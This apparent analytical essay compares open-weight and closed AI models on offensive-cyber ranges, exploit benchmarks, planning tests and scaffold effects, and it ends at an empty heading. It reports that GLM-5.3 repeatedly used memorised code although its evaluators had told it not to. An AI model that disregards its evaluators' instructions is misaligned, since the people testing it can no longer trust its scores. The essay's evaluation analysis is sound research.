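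Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 16 for Opus 4.6 in April. AISI's method of matching models would put Kimi K3 a little over five months behind on this range, a shorter lag than GLM-5.2's. This estimate is rough because the April average comes from a second-hand summary and AISI may have changed its set-up since.

Kimi K3 completed one of its ten attempts, which raises its average noticeably. The other nine must have stopped at around step 15. The best two closed models completed six and seven attempts out of ten. If the leading US models' average of 28.5 steps describes those two, their failed attempts ended at around step 22, so even when they failed they usually got further than Kimi K3 did.

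### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

A model with a true success rate of 10% would therefore have a 65% chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts. If AISI had repeated the exercise with such a model, there would have been a 35% chance of no completions. Even a model with a true rate of 2% would have an 18% chance of at least one success.

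A 95% confidence interval is the standard way to express this uncertainty. For one success in ten attempts, the exact interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true success rate were 0.3%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 45%, they would produce at most one success about as rarely. Rates between those limits are reasonably compatible with the result. The intervals for the closed models are also wide.

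| Complete runs out of ten | Model | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | best closed result by July 2026 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals for one and six successes overlap, but this doesn't show whether the two rates differ, so we use Fisher's exact test to compare them directly. Kimi K3 and a closed model with six successes have seven successes between them in 20 attempts. If the models were equally good, those seven would be spread at random among the 20 attempts, and Kimi K3 would have one or none of them 2.9% of the time. Doubling that to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the closed model with seven successes, p is about 0.02.

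Combining the two closed models, with 13 successes in 20 attempts, lowers p to about 0.007. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because UK AISI and CAISI were comparing Kimi K3 with the best closed results they had, and the best of several results is likely to include some good luck. The counts can also vary considerably between tests. Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May. AISI may have tested an updated version, but two sets of ten attempts by an unchanged model would differ by at least that much quite often (p ≈ 0.37).

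The average step count makes better use of the data, because an attempt that stops at step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. But because one of Kimi K3's attempts reached step 32 and its mean is 17, the standard error is at least about 1.7 steps, which makes the 95% margin of error at least roughly four steps either way. The 11.5-step gap to the closed models is therefore probably real. The six-step lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, although Kimi K3's higher score on ExploitBench supports it.

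All these calculations treat the attempts as independent and apply only to this network. Ten more attempts per model would narrow the intervals considerably. If the models kept succeeding at rates of one in ten and six in ten, 20 attempts each would bring p down to 0.002. Finding out whether Kimi K3 would do as well on a different network would require tests on more ranges.

### Irregular's scenarios

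Irregular, an AI security company, tested Kimi K3 separately on its own copy of the weights. Its tests include Atomic Tasks, which are well-defined technical problems, and CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole multi-stage attack and recover when something fails. In a third suite, FrontierCyber, the model must achieve objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

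Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did well on the Atomic Tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve a CyScenarioBench scenario, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 also did well on the Atomic Tasks, but it solved no CyScenarioBench scenario and often got no further than the early stages. AISI and Irregular used different networks and software, and both found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks.

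CyScenarioBench also gives a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, still completed no scenario in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, which suggests a lag of three to six months. First success is a generous measure, though, because a single lucky run is enough to meet it.

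Irregular offers an explanation that AISI does not. It thinks Kimi K3 knows enough about security, and that the remaining gap has more to do with reliability in staying on course over a long operation, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. Irregular's staff could see what the model was doing when it failed, so their opinion deserves more weight than an inference from step counts. But they don't say how many attempts failed for each reason. FrontierCyber is also technically much harder than the other suites, and a model that plans well can still fail there because it can't find or exploit a flaw.

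The leading closed models also scored low on FrontierCyber in July. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 15% of the medium ones. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 30%, so the gap between open-weight and closed models on this suite is now much larger than it was when Kimi K3 came out.

### Later open-weight models

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model very capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular published its results in October. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular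 had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had completed 12 of 12.

These fractions are only roughly comparable because the sets of scenarios were not identical. They also depend on the number of attempts, since one success was enough to count a scenario as solved. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a given scenario at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between three out of 13 and nine out of ten, and differences in scenario difficulty would have to be large to explain it.

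In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 came much closer to the closed model. It wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Mythos Preview dates from April, while Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra, from September. The newer closed model may account for much of the difference between the two findings, so together they don't establish that GLM-5.3 has caught up on writing exploits but not on long attacks.

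A test by the evaluation company Vals AI avoids that problem because it ran the same two models on an easier and a harder network. In November, Mediafax, citing WIRED, reported that a restricted-access OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives across both networks and a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73%. On the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are simple averages of the scores on the two networks, DeepSeek's model did slightly better on the easier one, about 78% to 75%.

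This is the clearest sign in these tests that the gap grows as the attack gets longer, but it is based on six objectives. Objectives in an attack tend to depend on one another, so a single obstacle could have kept DeepSeek's model from completing any of the six. The harder network may also have required different technical skills.

Open-weight models came closest to closed ones on a set of private web tasks. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 the top score, 22 out of 100, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 21 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 12. The tasks aren't trivial, since they involve a chain of four stages, and developers can't have trained on them. BB Arena sells training material for AI security, and its ranking is very different from AISI's. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on The Last Ones in July, solved only 12 of BB Arena's tasks.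 Refusals may have lowered some closed models' scores. Evidently, how models rank on one cyber test is a poor predictor of how they rank on another.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly used code it remembered from training, even though Irregular had told it not to, and this affects how to read its scores. In a test where it had to find flaws planted in open-source software, remembered code contributed to about 80% of its successes, according to Realtid. A model that remembers the original program can presumably compare it with the altered version and notice what changed. That would work less well against real flaws, which are in the original too. Remembered code is more likely to help in tests built from public software than in tests on a private network like The Last Ones.

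### Undefended and hardened networks

The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a well-run company because it has a built-in route, no defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. These simplifications may also change which models do best. A model that makes many noisy attempts until one works can score well on the range. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, so a model with a 10% success rate on the range couldn't count on getting ten tries.

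AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a research company with automated protection on its machines and no planted attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

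The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports July results in which GPT-5.6 Sol is the best model on The Last Ones and comes close to finishing the whole attack on average. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on Zero Energy, so Kimi K3's one complete run on The Last Ones is no reason to expect it to defeat a hardened network.

Zero Energy has no human defenders, AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers them a lower bound. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable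 security team. AISI plans to run models from other companies on Zero Energy, but the results published in December cover only OpenAI's.

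## Experiments that vary how much planning a task demands

AISI's step counts don't show whether a model stalled on The Last Ones because it planned poorly or because it lacked cyber skill. Researchers can separate these causes by giving a model the same goal twice, once with step-by-step instructions and once without. If open-weight models are especially weak at planning, removing the instructions should hurt their performance more than it hurts that of closed models. The most thorough experiment of this kind comes from medical research rather than cybersecurity.

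### Brain scans with and without instructions

*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 tasks in neuroimaging, the analysis of brain scans. Sixteen tasks need a single tool, 23 need a pipeline of several steps, five analyse a group of participants, and 12 contain faulty input, such as a corrupted image, which the model should report. All 19 models worked in the same agent framework. Each model did every task twice, once with an analysis protocol that names the tools, processing steps and settings, and once without it. The goal, data, required output and marking were the same in both versions. A program compared the output with a reference answer. For most tasks, the score is the share of participants whose scans the model handled correctly.

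| Average score over 56 tasks | With protocol | Without protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Lowest closed model | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Lowest open-weight model | 0.497 | 0.125 |

Without the protocol, the closed models' scores fell by 0.09 on average and never by more than 0.16, while the open-weight models' scores fell by 0.38 on average. The difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores rose from 0.149 to 0.291. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models they tested depend more on instructions than the closed models do.

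Those eight models are all fairly small. Six belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two are Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers ran them on local machines, and the largest, a version of Qwen3.5, has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 23 times as many. NIBench includes no Kimi, DeepSeek or GLM-5 series models, while its closed group includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It therefore compares the strongest closed models with open-weight models that a university laboratory can host, and its results don't show how Kimi K3 would perform without a protocol. Larger models didn't always score higher even within the open-weight group, where the best score without the protocol came from a Qwen model with only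 27 billion parameters.

Each model did each version once, so small differences between models mean little, but average losses of 0.09 and 0.38 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Time limits may have hurt the open-weight models more, because a run that exceeds its limit scores zero, and a model on local hardware that has to work out its own method could easily take too long. The framework builds on Anthropic's software for agents, which might favour Claude, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were among the three models that lost least.

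A harder problem is that the protocol supplies knowledge as well as a plan. Without the protocol, a model has to know which programs neuroimaging researchers normally use, in what order and with what settings. A model that had memorised the standard procedures would do well with hardly any planning. Because the reference answers are fixed, a model could also lose marks for choosing a different but defensible method.

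In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues had models write notes on what they learned from 28 of the tasks, then tested whether the notes helped on the other 28, with all the protocols withheld. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.363 on the new tasks with its own notes and 0.452 with notes written by Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.798 with its own notes. The stronger models' notes closed only about a fifth of the gap between GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-4.7-Flash probably lacked more than written know-how. But notes from other tasks are much less helpful than a protocol for the task itself, and these comparisons also rest on single runs.

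Because processing brain scans is harmless, models have no reason to refuse and developers have no reason to filter neuroimaging manuals out of the training data, which removes two complications of cyber tests. But neuroimaging pipelines are public knowledge and the tools behave the same way every time, whereas no manual describes the route through The Last Ones. A planning weakness on brain scans would make a planning weakness in cyberattacks more plausible without showing how large it is. A direct test would run the same cyber range twice, giving the model the route in only one version.

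### The same scores as odds

The best closed model scored almost the maximum on the first version of NIBench, which affects how we interpret the widening gap. Converting the scores to odds, as CAISI's item response model does, avoids this ceiling and gives a very different result.

Removing the protocol nearly doubled the gap in percentage points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, but cut the ratio of their odds of success by about two thirds. With the protocol, the closed model's odds were 0.994/0.006, or about 166 to 1, and the open-weight model's were about 5.5 to 1, a ratio of about 30. Without it, the odds were about 18.6 to 1 and 1.9 to 1, a ratio of about 10.

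| Comparison | Difference, with protocol | Difference, without | Odds ratio, with protocol | Odds ratio, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed against best open-weight | 0.149 | 0.291 | 30 | 10 |
| Lowest closed against lowest open-weight | 0.438 | 0.685 | 15 | 30 |

Among the lowest scorers in each group, the gap instead grew on both scales, as it would if the weaker open-weight models were poor at planning.

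The shrinking gap at the top isn't good evidence of an effect in either direction, because a single task out of 56 could reverse it. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 55 tasks and, judging by its score, lost only a third of a mark on the other. If it had failed one more task outright, its odds with the protocol would have been 41 to 1, about 7.5 times those of the best open-weight model. Withholding the protocol would then have appeared to widen the gap slightly.

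The comparison of average losses also depends on the scale, although those losses look more reliable. A fall of 0.38 cuts a model's odds by at least about fivefold, wherever it starts, and a fall of 0.09 from a score of 0.97 cuts them by a factor of 4.4. Removing the protocol may therefore have made the tasks harder by a similar amount for every model, with the closed models having more ability to spare. Points still matter to someone who needs the scans analysed, because they measure the share of the work that comes back correct. But the claim that open-weight models have a special weakness in planning requires a scale on which equal losses of ability appear equal, and nobody has shown that points or odds have that property for NIBench.

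Without the protocol, the three best open-weight models lost 0.14 on single-tool tasks, which require choosing one operation, and 0.61 on pipelines, which require combining several. The larger loss on pipelines fits the planning explanation well, but simple arithmetic could produce much of the same pattern.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. The model completes the task with probability

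p^n.

A model that is 99% reliable at each step would complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones 72% of the time. A model that is 97% reliable would complete them 38% of the time. This 34-point difference on the full task can arise even if the weaker model is no worse at planning.

The pipelines in NIBench could work the same way. If losing the protocol makes a model fail 14% of the single operations it would otherwise get right, it will complete six such operations in a row about 40% of the time. That is a loss of 0.60, close to the 0.61 that Zhong and colleagues measured. They don't give the number of steps in a typical pipeline, so this shows only that accumulation could explain the loss.

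One can also ask how long a task a model can finish with a given success rate s. Solving the formula for the number of steps gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, while one that is right 97% of the time has the same chance of completing about 23. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. For the same reason, two models that score almost equally on short tests can differ greatly on long ones.

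One experiment removes the need for planning. Each model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. In the first test, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best of them, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

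Larger models kept going for longer, even though small models also had the knowledge the task needs. The open-weight models in NIBench were small, so some of the performance they lost on pipelines may come from poor execution over many steps, which would presumably affect a larger open-weight model less.

Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns and inserted wrong totals at chosen rates. The more mistakes the record of a model's past answers contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models still showed this effect, including very large open-weight ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

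The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among models that reason first, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, managed just over 100. R1 was therefore far behind GPT-5 but close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the spread was among the closed models. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% reliability per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 do 18 times as many additions.

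Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. In real tasks, an agent can take many actions, some much harder than others. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 of The Last Ones, for instance, looks more like the result of one hard obstacle than of a small, constant risk of error at every step.

The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, and most of the difference between the two models depends on this assumption. If each model noticed every error and retried the failed step once, the 97% model would fail a step only when both attempts failed, which would happen 0.09% of the time. It would then complete 32 steps 97% of the time, and the 99% model would complete them 99.7% of the time. The difference would fall from 34 points to less than three.

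Recovery then depends on noticing the error. If the 97% model catches only half its mistakes, it completes the task about 61% of the time, compared with 97% when it catches them all. A second attempt also needs a fair chance of working, and a model that misunderstands a step may make the same mistake again. The ability to notice errors could therefore separate models on long tasks more than their skill at individual steps, and it is a large part of revising a plan.

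### Knowing when to stop

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this ability. They built 263 pairs of office-style tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the model should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a tool that fails or two records that contradict each other, so the model should refuse or ask a question instead. A model that always acts or always refuses gets every pair wrong.

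Six of the 17 models were open-weight, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, so the open-weight group was considerably stronger than in NIBench. Both groups handled about 80% of the tasks in which they should act, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. When the right choice was to stop, the closed models did so 62.4% of the time and the open-weight models 53.1% (p = 0.037).

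Scores differed greatly by type of problem. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which models got both halves right. The group averages are based on each model's published scores.

| Reason to stop | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| A critical tool fails | 61.8 | 44.1 |
| A new risk emerges during the task | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| The action has high stakes | 41.3 | 27.5 |
| Two pieces of evidence conflict | 28.5 | 26.1 |
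| The request leaves out a detail | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 37.2 | 42.2 |

The open-weight models were as good as the closed ones at spotting a missing detail and somewhat better with ambiguous requests. They did worse when a tool failed or a risk appeared partway through a task, which are the cases most like a long attack going wrong. But the two groups did almost equally well with conflicting evidence, which also comes to light partway through, and this is evidence against the open-weight models having a general difficulty in reacting to what they discover.

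Part of the 9.3-point difference may also come from how the models report a problem. Liu and colleagues count a stop as correct only if the model explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. The open-weight models more often stopped without explanation, in 21.7% of cases compared with 15.8% for the closed models, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 37.6% of its runs. Users may reasonably want an explanation, but giving one does not help a model carry out an attack. If these silent halts counted as stopping, the difference between the groups would shrink to roughly three points.

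The closed models ran in their own developers' scaffolds, and the open-weight models ran in one called OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues swapped the scaffolds for four models, and the difference between the groups' results remained. Each model did each task only once. With six open-weight models, one or two unusual ones can also move the group average. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on high-stakes actions, where it got just 6.7% of the pairs right.

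The tool-failure result is the relevant one for dangerous capabilities, because a model that carries on after its tool has broken wastes effort and may do damage its user didn't want. Reluctance to take a high-stakes action is different, because an attacker would want a model that scores badly on it.

### How long a task open-weight models can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a longer record. METR, a nonprofit research institute, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. METR tries to use tasks that no one could split into independent pieces, such as debugging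 a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Long tasks in this set therefore require a lot of replanning, although their individual steps may also be harder.

The table lists METR's estimates for open-weight models on its original set of tasks, each with an earlier closed model of similar horizon.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | Similar closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
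| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | GPT-4, 5 min | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 min | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 30 min | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | o1, 41 min | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 min | 8 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, three times Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes. Measured in months, however, the lag is not much larger than on other tests. Kimi K2 Thinking came out about eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its nearest match on METR's tasks, and was 6.7 months behind on Epoch's general index, measured by threshold crossing. Under Epoch's strict rule, the lag on METR's tasks runs only from April 2025, when o3 became the first closed model to do clearly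 better than 58 minutes, so it is also just under seven months. These horizons are therefore weak evidence, at best, that open-weight models trail further on long tasks than they do in general.

METR's first report on the original DeepSeek-R1, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), gives the planning explanation more support. R1 scored slightly higher than o1-preview on general agentic tasks, roughly level with the best models of September 2024. On RE-Bench, a set of long AI research tasks, it did about as well as GPT-4o and worse than every other leading model. Yet on Epoch's index, R1 was just short of a level that o1 had first reached only the month before. An open-weight model with strong benchmark scores therefore did much worse on open-ended research, but this is one model from early 2025.

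The estimates are uncertain. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gave the model a horizon of 30 minutes, but METR later revised this to the 18 minutes shown in the table. The model was also very sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

Cheap open-weight models might close some of the gap with closed models through repeated attempts. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's curves to calculate how many tries a Chinese model would need to match the best American model of its time. For most pairs, two tries were enough. Kimi K2 Thinking needed more than two to match Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that Opus solved half the time.

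This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but attempts at the same task are correlated in METR's data. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model with that pattern solved the mixed third half the time, its overall success rate would be 50%. Two attempts would raise that to 75% if they were independent, but here they would raise it only to 58%. No number of attempts would raise it past 67%, because repetition helps with careless errors but not with tasks the model can't do.

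Most of METR's tasks are harmless, but CAISI's separate tests of Kimi K2 Thinking gave similar results. On agentic cyber and software tasks, CAISI found it weaker than GPT-5 and than Claude Opus 4, which was then about six months old. Both models also have longer horizons than Kimi K2 Thinking on METR's tasks, at 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4.

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its tracker on 19 November 2025, and its updates from then until May 2026 added only closed models. METR's time horizons therefore can't show whether Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on long tasks as it did on Epoch's index.

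## How test conditions change the measured gap

GLM-5.2 received two different scores on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks in July 2026, although its published weights do not change. CAISI gave it 21.4% in its own assessment, dated 8 July. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% in their joint assessment of Kimi K3 (The Decoder reported 24.4%).

The institutes give no reason for the difference. Chance could explain it, but that is not very likely. CAISI reports a margin of 0.9 points for its score, apparently one standard error. If the second score has a similar margin, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. CAISI ran its own version of the benchmark, with a limit of 300 messages per task and a setting called AutoNudge turned on. The two institutes didn't publish the scaffold, budget or nudge setting for the joint test, so any of these could have differed.

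Three points are small next to the 52-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, but they matter when scores are closer. Kimi K3's 32% comes from the joint test, while GPT-5.5's 41% matches the figure in CAISI's report, so the apparent 9-point gap between them may compare results from different set-ups. If the joint set-up would have raised GPT-5.5's score by three points, as it did GLM-5.2's, the gap was closer to 12 points.

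### Reminders and prompts

Reminders during a test can change scores a lot, and sometimes lower them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models in the same plain scaffold, first without reminders and then with them. Models were reminded to submit their work after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate after using three-quarters of their turns, and to continue if they stopped early. Each model had three attempts at each of the 41 flaws. The table shows, for five of the models, the number of flaws on which each reached the third of the benchmark's five stages.

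| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Reminders widened GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 from 13 flaws to 19 and cut Gemini's lead from 16 to 5. Part of Gemini's fall came from connection failures, which became about three times as common and ended attempts early. An evaluator who switches reminders on can't know in advance whether the gap will grow or shrink.

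Leaving out a developer's recommended prompt can lower a model's score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three tests and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 96.7%. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have been roughly 4 to 9 points behind. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, so the benefit may come largely from putting the answer where the marking program can find it.

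When scores are close to 100%, a formatting problem like this can look like a large difference in ability. A fall from 97.3% to 92.3% cuts a model's odds of success by two-thirds. That is about 190 points on CAISI's ability scale, almost the gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mathematics is only one of CAISI's domains, so the overall score would move much less. CAISI doesn't report how much a tailored prompt would help the closed models. If it would help them too, tailoring the prompt only for GLM-5.2 makes the gap look too small.

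### Shared and native scaffolds

CAISI runs its agentic tests in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Brand and Lambert object to such simple scaffolds. They point out that models tested this way appear unable to port whole applications to another programming language, yet someone has ported Bun, a large JavaScript tool, with a million changed lines of code. They want evaluators to use each model's preferred scaffold and prompts.

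The example is good evidence that simple scaffolds understate what models can do. But they would exaggerate the gap only if they understated open-weight models more than closed ones, which the example doesn't show.

CAISI holds scaffolds and token budgets constant "to ensure comparability". Vats and Golev (2026) likewise argue in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that if the scaffold changes along with the model, nobody can tell which caused a difference in the scores. But results obtained this way may hold only for the scaffold the evaluator chose.

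In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of scaffold matters. They ran two closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra) and three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in the same four scaffolds. They also ran the closed models in their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (general command-line work), ALE-CLI (professional workflows) and Terminal-Bench 4 (harder command-line problems). The table shows the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, in points out of 100, calculated from the paper's scores.

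| Scaffold | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 2.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 5.9 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| PI | 6.6 | 10.4 | 28.6 |
| openJiuwen | 2.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| Each model's best scaffold | 4.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |

On Terminal-Bench 4, closed models' lead is three times as large in PI as in DeepSeek Harness. Some of that difference is luck, because each model did each of the 63 tasks only once. But closed models are ahead in every scaffold on every test. Letting each model use its best scaffold doesn't shrink their lead, since the last row is within a point of the average of the four rows above it in all three columns. On this evidence, a shared scaffold makes the gap less certain but not larger on average.

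Models didn't reliably score highest in their own developer's scaffold. DeepSeek V4 Pro got its highest score on Terminal-Bench 4 in DeepSeek Harness, but its lowest scores on the other two tests. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex. Li and colleagues didn't test Kimi K3 in Moonshot's Kimi Code, which might have suited it better.

Individual models can still score much lower in a harness that suits them poorly. GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4 by 49 points in PI but by 25 in openJiuwen. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi K3 did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. In one task, Kimi K3 ran a command that never finished. PI has no default time limit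 on commands, so the run hung until the task's deadline, whereas openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and Kimi K3 found the fault and recovered.

Closed models had trouble as well. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands and 30% in PI, below GLM-5.3's 32%.

Single runs can make scaffolds look more influential than they are. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software repairs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same set-up changed the same share. No scaffold consistently performed best across the models.

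One exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs of each. As a result, it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard repairs by about 24 points in OpenCode and 37 in mini-SWE-agent. On a larger set of mostly easier repairs, it trailed by 10 to 12 points in all three scaffolds.

Two other experiments compared shared scaffolds directly with native ones and found effects in opposite directions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, which is Opus's native scaffold, and then tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi in their own developers' scaffolds. The change raised Kimi's average score by 0.055 and GPT-5.5's by 0.019. The shared scaffold had therefore exaggerated Kimi's gap to both closed models, though the ranking stayed the same. Each model's best score from three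 attempts changed by at most 0.035, so the scaffold mainly affected how consistent the models were.

*ClawsBench* (2026) found that closed models also perform worse in a generic scaffold. On simulated office work, four of them completed 2 to 29 percentage points more tasks in their own scaffolds than in OpenClaw. Explicit task instructions reduced the advantage to 1 to 6 points. A comparison that gives closed models their own scaffolds and puts open-weight models in OpenClaw could therefore overstate the gap substantially. AgentAbstain, which tests whether models know when to stop, used that arrangement, although its result held when the scaffolds were swapped for four models.

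A shared scaffold usually has no consistent effect on the gap, but an occasional bad match between model and scaffold can add or remove tens of points. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7 to 5.7 points across seven scaffolds, while one Qwen model's scores differed by 39 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Testing each model in two or three scaffolds would catch most of these mismatches. AISI did no special elicitation for open-weight models and thinks this understates their capabilities only slightly, which is plausible as long as none of them was badly matched to its tools.

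### Precision and hosting

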